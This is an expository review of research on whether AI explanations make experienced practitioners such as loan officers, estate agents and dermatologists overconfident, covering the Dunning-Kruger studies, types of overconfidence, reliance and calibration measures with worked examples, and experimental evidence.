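# AI Explanations, Overconfidence and the Dunning-Kruger Effect in Experienced Practitioners

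## What it means to overrate one's own judgement when an AI explains itself

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for showing why an AI system gave a particular output, or how it reaches its outputs in general. Banks and hospitals routinely use AI predictions, and Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for their users to understand them. Most research on explanations has examined whether they help people judge the AI. A smaller body of work examines whether reading them leads people such as doctors, loan officers and estate agents to overrate their own skill. Psychologists call this tendency overconfidence. Its most famous form is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who are worst at a task overrate themselves the most.

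Suppose a loan officer works with an AI that predicts whether applicants will repay. On one file, the explanation shows that the applicant's income strongly influenced the prediction. She would have looked at income too, and she comes to feel that she understands the system. On the next file, the AI predicts a default. She disagrees, overrules it and approves the loan.

It is not yet clear whether she has overrated herself. She may be right about the second applicant, and even if that borrower defaults, one bad loan shows little, since someone who is right eight times in ten is still wrong twice. Showing that she overrates herself requires comparing how often she expects to be right with how often she is right, over a run of similar files. If she expects eight in ten and gets six, she overrates herself. Showing that the explanation is to blame also requires comparing those figures with what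 she or a similar officer would have expected and achieved without it, because she may already have been too sure of herself before the AI arrived.

Whether her overruling does harm also depends on the AI. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, and over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. The usual goal is to follow the AI when it is accurate, or at least more accurate than oneself, and otherwise to disregard it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) call this appropriate reliance in *Knowing About Knowing*. A loan officer who overrates herself will probably lean toward under-reliance, but overrating herself doesn't always lead to it. If she gets six in ten of these files right and the AI gets only five, she still does better to follow her own judgement.

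In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) illustrate the opposite effect with a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the AI puts considerable weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this a minor factor, and the surprise makes her doubt her own assessments of new clients and rely more on the AI for them. The same theory applies to both officers. People cannot observe their own accuracy directly, so they judge it from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind or whether something seems off. Agreement with the AI should make the task feel easy and raise confidence, and disagreement should lower confidence.

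The half of the theory about agreement has little support so far. In April 2025 the same researchers asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict the repayment of peer-to-peer loans, and kept 152 after dropping inattentive participants. Those who thought the AI's logic closely matched their own barely changed their confidence, apart from a small and only marginally significant rise on loans that people tend to judge well. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the participants rated the match themselves and the researchers did not vary it at random. Still, it counts somewhat against the idea that the officer overrules the AI because she has just agreed with it.

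### The 1999 studies

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed a reason people might fail to notice their own incompetence. They gave Cornell University undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar, then asked them to rank themselves against their fellow students from 0 (the bottom) to 99 (the top). The logic and grammar tests had definite right answers, while the humour test measured how closely students' ratings of 30 jokes agreed with those of professional comedians.

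| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th |
| Logical reasoning, 20 questions | 45 | 12th | 68th |
| English grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 10th | 67th |
| Card problems in logic, 10 questions | 140 | 13th | 55th |

On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low. But the weakest students did not rate themselves above the strongest. On the 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter placed their scores at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter placed theirs at the 68th.

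Kruger and Dunning argue that the skill needed to produce a right answer is often the same skill needed to recognise one. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it, and for the same reason will not see the mistake on rereading. When they had the best and worst grammar students mark five classmates' papers, the worst students marked less accurately, and seeing better papers did not lead them to lower their opinion of their own. In the study with card problems, they gave half the students a short lesson in the logic involved. Among students in the bottom quarter, those who took the lesson lowered their average estimate of how many of the ten problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, which was much nearer the truth. Those without the lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

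Critics hold that much of the pattern is a statistical artefact. Kruger and Dunning themselves expected the effect only under two conditions. The first is that skill depends mostly on knowledge, as it does in grammar but not in golf. The second is that people know enough to think they could find the answer, which is why hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. Judging loans seems to meet both conditions. An explanation might help meet the second by giving a person just enough of a theory to feel capable, but this is conjecture. The 1999 studies did not involve AI or people who did the task for a living.

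### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers several errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three.

Overestimation is expecting a better result than one gets, as when a student thinks she answered five of ten questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people, as when a student believes she has the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people many questions such as the length of the Nile, and have them answer each with a range they are 90% sure of, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

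The loan officer could make any of these mistakes. She might expect to be right on eight files in ten but be right on only six, or think she is the best judge of credit in the branch when she is average. Or she might estimate an applicant's future income within a far narrower range than her information justifies.

A person can make one of these errors without the others, or even err in opposite directions at once. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. They argue that people know only roughly how well they did and even less about how others did, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Someone who expected to get five out of ten on a quiz that turned out to be very hard might score two, guess that she scored three, and guess that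 the others scored four. She has overestimated her score and ranked herself too low.

On the 20-question logic test in the 1999 data, the students as a group placed their scores too high, at the 61st percentile, but guessed their number of right answers almost exactly (13.3 against 12.9). The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile and placed their scores at the 62nd, which is overplacement, though they also overestimated their raw scores. An experiment that asks practitioners how many cases they will get right measures overestimation, and its result may not apply to how they rank themselves against colleagues or the AI.

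### Self-confidence, trust and understanding

The loan officer's opinions of the AI are easy to confuse with her opinion of herself. Self-confidence is her estimate of her own accuracy. Trust is her willingness to rely on the AI. Perceived understanding is how well she thinks she understands what the AI is doing, which may differ from how well she would score on a test of it.

*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) shows that reported trust can be a poor guide to behaviour. Its 529 online participants played a game in which diners who split the bill each choose a cheap or an expensive dish, and a computer adviser was available to help. People who claimed more familiarity with such games reported more trust in the adviser but followed it less. They may have reported more trust out of politeness. Or they may have thought the advice was good but their own judgement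 was better, in which case a trust questionnaire would not have measured what drove their choices.

People can likewise feel that they understand an AI better than tests show they do. Von Zahn and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with 149 German estate agents, some of whom saw how the AI's price predictions depended on a flat's features. Those agents rated their trust in the AI about one point higher on a seven-point scale, but they were no better at guessing the price it would predict. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that when a language model explains its reasons in detailed, confident prose, people struggle to tell whether they have understood the explanation or merely read a fluent one, and may credit themselves with the understanding.

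Self-confidence can shift even without an explanation. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved toward the AI's displayed confidence, and the shift could persist after the AI was removed. A confidence score gives no reason for an output, so an experiment that adds explanations and confidence scores together cannot separate their effects.

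### What the explanations look like

The simplest explanations highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as words or passages in a text, or regions of an X-ray marked with a coloured overlay. He and colleagues used a related kind of explanation, built from the logical units of a passage, in a logical reasoning task.

Explanations of predictions from data in columns, such as a loan application, commonly list how much each feature contributed. Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), a widely used method, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. If the model predicts €400,000 for flats on average and €460,000 for this one, SHAP might add €90,000 for its living space and subtract €30,000 for its age. SHAP calculates each contribution by averaging how much the prediction changes when that feature is added,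 over the different orders in which the features could be added.

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had each participant build a house with a software robot in the video game Minecraft. One version displayed a decision tree, a branching chart of yes-or-no conditions that ends in an action, beside the game and highlighted the branch in use. Another version gave only a short phrase stating the robot's current choice. To measure what people understood rather than what they felt they understood, the researchers interrupted the game every two minutes with factual questions, including what the robot would do next.

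The written reasons that language models give for their answers read like a colleague's account of a decision, but they may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Local explanations, such as highlights, written reasons and SHAP figures for a single flat, explain one case. A global explanation shows how the system behaves across all cases. Von Zahn and colleagues gave their estate agents a chart for each of eight features, showing how the predicted price changes with, say, living space. They added local explanations for three example flats, but none for the flats that the agents had to price. Bauer et al. (2023) also studied German estate agents, but explained individual price predictions to them. A full decision tree with its active branch highlighted is both a global and a local explanation. The loan officer drew a global conclusion from a local explanation, but the fact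 that income counted heavily in one file does not mean that it will in the next.

### Who counts as experienced

Studies measure experience in at least four ways. The most common is years in the job, but studies differ in where they set the cutoffs and which years they count. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, split their radiologists at six years. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) starts its top band at ten years, so a radiologist with seven years is in the upper group of one study and the middle group of the other. The four radiologists in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* averaged 9.4 years in radiology but only 3.3 years reading mammograms, the task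 being studied.

Other studies use a person's score on a test of the task, or their own rating of how familiar they are with it. The fourth measure is familiarity with AI tools, which a trainee may have even when a veteran doesn't.

These measures can contradict one another. Schaffer and colleagues asked people three questions about familiarity and then gave them an eleven-question test, and those who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.3). More years of experience don't always mean better performance either. Of the two radiologists in *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, the one with 15 years' experience performed better unaided than the one with 26. Yu and colleagues found that none of the factors they recorded for radiologists (years of experience, specialism, experience with AI tools and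 unaided accuracy) reliably predicted how much AI help would improve a person's readings. Studies can also define "expert" loosely. The finance and insurance workers who predicted loan repayments counted as experts because of their industry, and some may never have assessed a loan.

### Where researchers disagree

Some researchers hold that explanations inflate self-confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident once explanations appeared, but not more accurate. Von Zahn and colleagues argue instead that explanations correct overconfidence, because practitioners begin to doubt themselves when they see the AI using a different logic from their own. Paleja and colleagues support a third view, that explanations can make experts perform worse by distracting or misleading them, whether or not they affect self-confidence.

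## How self-confidence and reliance are measured in human-AI experiments

To test these views, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone, what the AI advised and what the person finally chose. They also need to know how confident the person was and what they were confident in. Two experimental designs provide most of this information.

### Deciding twice

In the more common design, the participant answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes the first answer. Psychologists call this design the judge-advisor system and used it to study how people take advice from one another. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 used a design of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay participants, so most of what researchers know about these measures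 doesn't come from experienced practitioners.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* why experiments need to record a person's answer before showing them the AI's advice. If a doctor agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis, she may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI, or she may have been about to make the same mistake herself. Researchers can only distinguish these cases if they know her first answer. In their experiment, 200 online participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake and rated their confidence. After seeing the AI's verdict, they answered and rated their confidence again.

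Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's may also change how they behave. Earlier researchers, as He and colleagues note, used this step because it reduces over-reliance. A practitioner who sees the AI's answer straight away might follow it more often than these experiments suggest.

### Choosing whether to delegate

In the other design, the participant chooses, case by case, whether to answer herself or hand the case to an AI whose answer she cannot see. *Knowing (Not) to Know* used this design in its experiments with estate agents and finance workers. Some participants first saw the explanations. All of them then estimated how often they would be right and how often the AI would be, before choosing which of the four flats or 30 loans to delegate. They could not reverse a decision, and they learned their results only at the end.

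Participants then had to predict every case, including those they had delegated, where only the AI's answer counted towards their pay. This removed the temptation to delegate just to finish sooner. It also gave the researchers an unaided answer for every case, so they could check whether participants had kept the cases they were good at.

For one of the four flats and five of the 30 loans, participants had to choose whether to hand over the case before seeing any of its details. If the explanations had taught people to predict better, their predictions should have improved on these blind cases too. If the explanations had only helped people see which cases to hand over, the improvement should have appeared only when they could look at the case before choosing.

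Because participants don't see the AI's answer before deciding whether to delegate, their choice reflects what they expect of themselves and the AI, not their reaction to a particular piece of advice. Researchers therefore need the two-step design to study what a loan officer does when the AI contradicts her.

### A worked example

Suppose a loan officer in the two-step design predicts whether each of ten applicants will repay or default. On her first answers, she and the AI are both right about three applicants. Only she is right about two, only the AI is right about four, and neither is right about one. Alone, she would score five and the AI would score seven.

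Since there are only two possible answers, she and the AI disagree on the six applications that only one of them got right. The AI is right on four of these, and she switches to its answer on one. She keeps her own answer on the two where the AI is wrong. She finishes with six right in total, one fewer than the AI would have had alone. The table compares this with two other things she could have done.

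| Measure | Formula | Switches on one of the four | Switches on all four | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | Right final answers | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 5/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 1/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Relative AI reliance | Right switches ÷ cases where she was wrong and the AI right | 1/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
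| Relative self-reliance | Right refusals ÷ cases where she was right and the AI wrong | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |

If she had switched on all four and kept her answers on the other two, she would have scored nine, which is better than either she or the AI could do alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. Following the AI every time would have given her only seven, the same score as the AI.

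The agreement and switch fractions show how often she followed the AI, but not whether she was right to. Suppose her only switch had been on one of the two loans where she was right and the AI was wrong. The fractions would still be 5/10 and 1/6, but she would have finished with four right instead of six. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that distinguish these cases. Relative AI reliance would fall from 1/4 to zero, and relative self-reliance would fall from 2/2 to 1/2.

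Both measures leave out the four applications on which she and the AI agreed from the start. If she keeps her answer after seeing that the AI agrees, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

This leaves few cases to count. The officer's relative self-reliance rests on two applications, so a single different choice would have halved it. The same problem arose in a real experiment by He and colleagues, who gave people six questions at a time, with wrong advice on two of them. A person's relative self-reliance on one set could therefore only be zero, a half or one. Schemmer and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on eight. But this made an AI that is normally right 86% of the time no better than chance, so it was not unreasonable for people to mostly ignore it.

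Researchers also calculate over-reliance and under-reliance in different ways. The officer wrongly rejected the AI's advice three times. *As Confidence Aligns* divides such errors by all tasks, which would put her under-reliance at 3/10, or 30%. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) divides them by the cases where the AI was right, which gives 3/7, or 43%. Schemmer and colleagues divide them by the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, which gives 3/4, or 75%. For over-reliance, the formula in *Are You Really Sure?* counts one of the three cases where the AI was wrong, even though she had made that mistake before she saw its answer. Percentages from different experiments are comparable only if the formulas match.

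These fractions don't suit estimates such as house prices, because people rarely give exactly the same figure as the AI. Researchers often use the weight of advice instead, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the gap between that figure and their first estimate. An estate agent who first says €300,000, sees the AI's estimate of €340,000 and settles on €310,000 has a weight of advice of 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. Like the switch fraction, this doesn't show whether she was right to move.

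### Overestimation, calibration and resolution

Suppose the loan officer is asked afterwards how many of her ten final answers were right, and she says eight. Her overestimation is her estimate minus the number she got right, or 8 − 6 = 2. A negative result would mean she had underestimated herself.

Other experiments ask for confidence as a percentage and measure calibration as mean confidence minus mean accuracy, so a perfect score is zero. If the officer's confidence in her final answers averages 80% and she gets 60% right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

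A gap of zero can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone is 90% sure on ten files and gets seven right, then 60% sure on another ten and gets eight right. Her confidence and her accuracy both average 75%, although she was much too sure on the first ten files and not sure enough on the rest. *Are You Really Sure?* and *As Confidence Aligns* therefore use a measure called expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, ignores whether that difference is positive or negative, and averages the results, giving larger groups more weight:

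Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

For these 20 files, the measure is ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points. It detects errors that the simple gap misses, but it does not show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident.

Neither measure shows whether someone knows which of her answers are wrong. This ability is called resolution, and a simple way to calculate it is to subtract mean confidence on wrong answers from mean confidence on right ones. Suppose an officer judges eight files, says she is 75% sure of each and gets six right. The gap between her mean confidence and her accuracy is zero, so she is perfectly calibrated by that measure. Her resolution is also zero, because she was equally sure of her right and wrong answers. A colleague also gets six right, but he is 80% sure of each right answer and 60% sure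 of each wrong one. His mean confidence is also 75%, so he is just as well calibrated by the same measure, but his resolution is 20 percentage points.

The difference matters when they can turn to an AI, because he can hand over the two files he doubts, while she has no reason to pick one file over another. But her expected calibration error is zero, while his is 30 points because he was right every time he said 80% and wrong every time he said 60%. With only eight files, that could easily be luck, but the example shows that a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

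Measuring resolution requires a confidence rating for every case. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* gave only one overall figure, so the researchers could measure their calibration but not their resolution. In the loan experiment, the researchers collected a rating for each case. They classed a loan as well judged if at least 70% of an earlier group had got it right, and checked whether participants were more confident on those loans. They did not compare each participant's confidence with her own right and wrong answers. This method keeps a participant's own answers out of the sorting, but a loan that most people misjudge may be easy for someone who knows that kind of borrower.

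*Are You Really Sure?* also classifies each answer separately. High confidence in a wrong answer counts as overconfidence, and low confidence in a right answer counts as underconfidence. This is useful because we would expect people to reject good advice on the particular cases where they are overconfident. But the results depend on where researchers set the cutoff between high and low confidence.

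### Confidence in what?

The officer estimated that eight of her final answers, given after she had seen the AI's advice, were right. If she had said eight about her own first answers, of which five were right, she would have overestimated by three. If she had said eight about the AI's answers, she would have been off by only one. An experiment cannot show whether she overrates her own judgement unless it makes clear which answers her estimate refers to.

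He and colleagues asked people how many of the last six questions they thought had been answered correctly "after receiving AI advice". This measures confidence in the joint result, so someone might give a high figure because she thinks well of the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a related problem with language models. A novice can usually get some idea of her level from the work she produces alone, but she learns much less about it from work done with a language model, which can look like an expert's.

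*As Confidence Aligns* shows how much the wording can matter. In one part of the experiment, people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, and answered and rated again. The AI's confidence averaged about 80%. People's average confidence differed from that by 7.9 points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final answers. Treating the second rating as self-confidence would therefore count some of the AI's confidence as the person's own.

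The AI can influence even a participant's first answer to a case, because by the tenth case they have seen the AI answer nine others. *As Confidence Aligns* dealt with this by having people make 40 predictions alone, 40 with the AI, and 40 more alone. Their confidence moved towards the AI's, and learning could not explain this because their accuracy did not change significantly between rounds. In the first round, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). This correlation disappeared in the second round and did not return in the third.

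Researchers also need to ask people how well they expect the AI to do, because reliance alone doesn't show why people accept or reject its advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may reject good advice because they overrate themselves, or because they distrust a machine that has made mistakes before. The officer's three wrong refusals could have had either cause. Asking people about both themselves and the AI also helps to interpret a fall in self-confidence. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, seeing explanations lowered people's expectations of themselves but barely changed their expectations of the AI, so they probably hadn't just decided that the task was hard for everyone.

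The response scale also affects what a study can show. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. These ratings can show a change in confidence but not overconfidence, because a rating of five out of seven is not a prediction of how often someone will be right. Their results on confidence are also hard to interpret. They write that people felt more confident after advice with explanations, but their results table shows a smaller rise with explanations (0.06) than without them (0.19).

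Researchers who measure perceived understanding also need to test actual understanding, for example with the estate agents' guesses at the AI's prices. Another test is to measure how people perform without the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model and then did worse in an exam without it, but did not recognise the decline. A questionnaire about how well they understood the material would probably not have revealed it.

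### Separating the explanation from the advice

When an experiment compares people working alone with people who get both advice and explanations, researchers cannot tell whether the advice or the explanations caused any difference. To isolate the effect of the explanations, they need to randomly assign people to receive the same advice with or without explanations, and measure confidence and accuracy in both groups.

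Schemmer and colleagues compared two groups who saw the AI's verdict on each review, but only one group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlights and 30% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 69% and 72%. Comparing the groups suggests that the highlights helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably worse at rejecting bad advice.

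Other experiments found that explanations improved one kind of reliance and worsened the other. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw example-based explanations resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. They accepted right advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but this comparison doesn't show whether adding examples works better than giving advice alone.

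A control group can show that explanations caused an effect, but the effect may not be better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) presented advice in two formats, each with and without written explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one format and 3.8 in the other. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, people can score better just by following it more often. The loan officer would have gone from six to seven that way without learning which of her own judgements to doubt.

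## The view that explanations inflate self-confidence

The argument that explanations inflate self-confidence has three premises:

1. Reading an explanation makes people feel that they understand the AI, or the task itself, better than they did before.
2. That feeling carries over into confidence in their own judgement.
3. Their confidence then rises by more than their accuracy.

On this view, even an accurate explanation can inflate confidence. Income may well have weighed heavily in the AI's prediction, as the loan officer read, but that was one fact about one applicant. It doesn't improve her predictions, even if she starts the next file surer of her own opinion. A clear, accurate explanation might even inflate her confidence more than a muddled one, because it gives her less reason to doubt.

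Some evidence supports each premise, but it comes from separate experiments on different people, and much of it concerns their confidence in the AI rather than in themselves.

### Feeling that one understands

People often believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. They taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

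Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms than before. They overrated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. How an AI turns a loan application into a prediction is also a causal mechanism, so the illusion could be large for it as well. Later researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices.

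*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* gives a likely reason. When people understand what they can observe about something, they assume they also understand the mechanism underneath. The loan officer can see that income mattered, so she may think she knows how the AI weighs income against debts and employment history, even though the explanation didn't include this.

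However, Rozenblit and Keil's result supports the first premise only indirectly. Their participants overrated their understanding before anyone had explained anything, and lowered their ratings after having to produce an explanation. The premise is about receiving an explanation, which is much less demanding. The paper on physics videos reports that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding after someone explains something to them, but it is about people watching online videos, not using an AI.

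Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading AI explanations. They gave non-technical users a spreadsheet-like display that used SHAP values to explain an AI's predictions about whether borrowers would default. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and another 107 took part online. Each explanation covered a single case, and the researchers observed how participants used these explanations to work out how the AI behaved in general. When the researchers examined this general understanding, participants lowered their ratings of how well they understood the AI.

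So people who have read AI explanations can think they understand more than they do, at least until they are tested. This is close to what the premise requires, but a fall in self-ratings after a test does not show whether the explanations had raised those ratings. People might have overrated their understanding just as much without any SHAP figures.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, did measure a rise in self-confidence. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online, none with a doctorate, and showed each of them seven charts of the kind researchers use to explain AI predictions, on topics including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw the full set twice, once with a short description of each chart and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. About half saw the GPT-5.6 Sol explanations first. After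 each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model behind the chart worked.

Their average rating was 3.61 without the written explanations and 3.96 with them. The estimated effect was 0.352 points after adjusting for the order and subject of the charts. Ratings rose for all seven charts, and rose more among people who seldom used explanation tools. The estimate was similar, at 0.433, in an earlier sample of 63 people who read explanations by the older model GPT-4o. Because the charts were already explanations, these figures measure the effect of adding written reasons to a chart, not of adding an explanation to bare advice.

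Nobody tested whether the participants' understanding of the AI had improved, or asked them to decide a case. A written guide to a confusing chart may well teach people something, which would justify a higher rating.

Part of the rise in perceived understanding may also have come from the explanations promoting the charts. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end by describing how the chart helps real users, including any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of the circuit-board chart therefore mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gives readers a reason to think well of the tool but does not explain how it works. The circuit-board chart also showed the largest rise in perceived understanding (0.53 points).

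It is also odd that people spent only about 5% longer on each page when it included a written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps the text saved them time puzzling over the chart, or perhaps many skimmed it and felt better informed anyway.

Studies of the public therefore give the premise reasonable support. The support would be stronger if an experiment had randomly assigned people to see an explanation or not and compared their perceived understanding with their test scores. *Knowing (Not) to Know* came close, finding that estate agents trusted the AI more after seeing explanations but were no better at predicting its prices. However, trusting an AI is different from feeling that one understands it.

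### From understanding the AI to confidence in oneself

The second premise is harder to support, because most researchers who study how explanations affect confidence have asked about confidence in the AI.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read a language model's answers and explanations and judge how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their confidence had a much higher expected calibration error than the models' own confidence in the same answers, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were too sure that the models were right. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, which summarises the experiments (301 participants), longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from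 wrong ones.

This is good evidence that an explanation can persuade without informing. But the participants became more confident in the model's answers, not in their own. Greater confidence in the AI should push a practitioner towards over-relying on it, while greater confidence in herself should push her towards under-relying on it.

A survey of 319 knowledge workers, also summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that trust in AI and self-confidence are associated with different behaviour. Workers who trusted generative AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate and steer its output.

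Truss and colleagues also examined whether feeling that they understood a prediction led participants to trust it more. The written explanations raised participants' ratings of trust in each prediction by 0.26 points on the five-point scale, and nearly all of this rise (0.24 points) was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. The researchers point out that this does not establish a cause, since they measured perceived understanding but did not vary it separately. Participants also gave both ratings for the same chart, so a generous mood might have raised both. The researchers did not ask participants about confidence in themselves, so the study cannot show whether that rose too.

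Research on internet searches provides better evidence that outside help can inflate people's view of themselves. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. The usual account is that people who rely on a partner's knowledge lose track of which knowledge is their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the idea to AI, suggesting that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get by asking.

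If the loan officer treats the AI's knowledge of default risk as partly her own, she has a reason to feel more capable on the next file. But the search experiments measured how well people thought they could explain things, which is closer to perceived understanding than to the kind of self-confidence a lender would need to measure. She could expect to explain default risk very well and still put her chance of being right about a particular applicant at 60%.

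*As Confidence Aligns* showed that an AI can shift people's confidence in their own predictions, but the AI did this by displaying a percentage, not an explanation. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the finance and insurance workers who thought the AI reasoned much as they did had the most reason to feel that they understood the task, but their confidence barely changed.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that fluent explanations raise people's sense of their own understanding as well as their trust in the AI. This is therefore still a hypothesis. The paper predicts a weaker effect in people who have other ways to judge their own ability, such as expertise in the field or regular feedback. A lender who learns which of her loans went bad has some protection, though that feedback may take years to arrive.

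### Confidence and accuracy among clinicians

Researchers can test the third premise without knowing how explanations affect confidence, by giving practitioners the same advice with and without an explanation.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, came close to doing this. Of the 116 clinicians who finished the study, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents (doctors training in the specialty), and one was a nurse consultant who screened patients for skin cancer. Each clinician judged whether magnified images of skin lesions showed melanomas or harmless moles. There were 14 different lesions, seven of each kind, and one was shown twice.

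The clinicians went through their set three times between July and December 2022, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they saw the diagnosis again with an explanation, which named the features the AI had detected, outlined them on the image, and showed whether the evidence for them was strong or weak. In every round, they rated their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 10.

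Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and the explanation. The table compares the second and third rounds. Its averages for confidence and trust combine the researchers' separate figures for lesions that the AI classified with higher and lower certainty.

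| Measure | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Mean confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | about 7.5 | about 7.8 | below 0.0001 |
| Mean trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | about 6.7 | about 7.0 | below 0.0001 |
| Diagnoses that matched the AI's | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Diagnoses that matched the AI's when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |

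The researchers report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25%, but the rise from about 7.5 to about 7.8 is less than 4%. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes on individual lesions, which gives extra weight to cases where a clinician began with a low rating. For example, a clinician who goes from 2 to 4 on one lesion (up 100%) and from 4 to 2 on another (down 50%) is no more confident on average, but the average percentage change is a rise of 25%. The very small p-value should also be read with some caution, because the test counted 1,714 readings separately although only 116 people made them.

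The clinicians became somewhat more confident without becoming detectably more accurate, as the third premise predicts. But ratings out of ten cannot show that they were overconfident. If they had been too unsure of themselves in the second round, a small rise in confidence would have improved their calibration.

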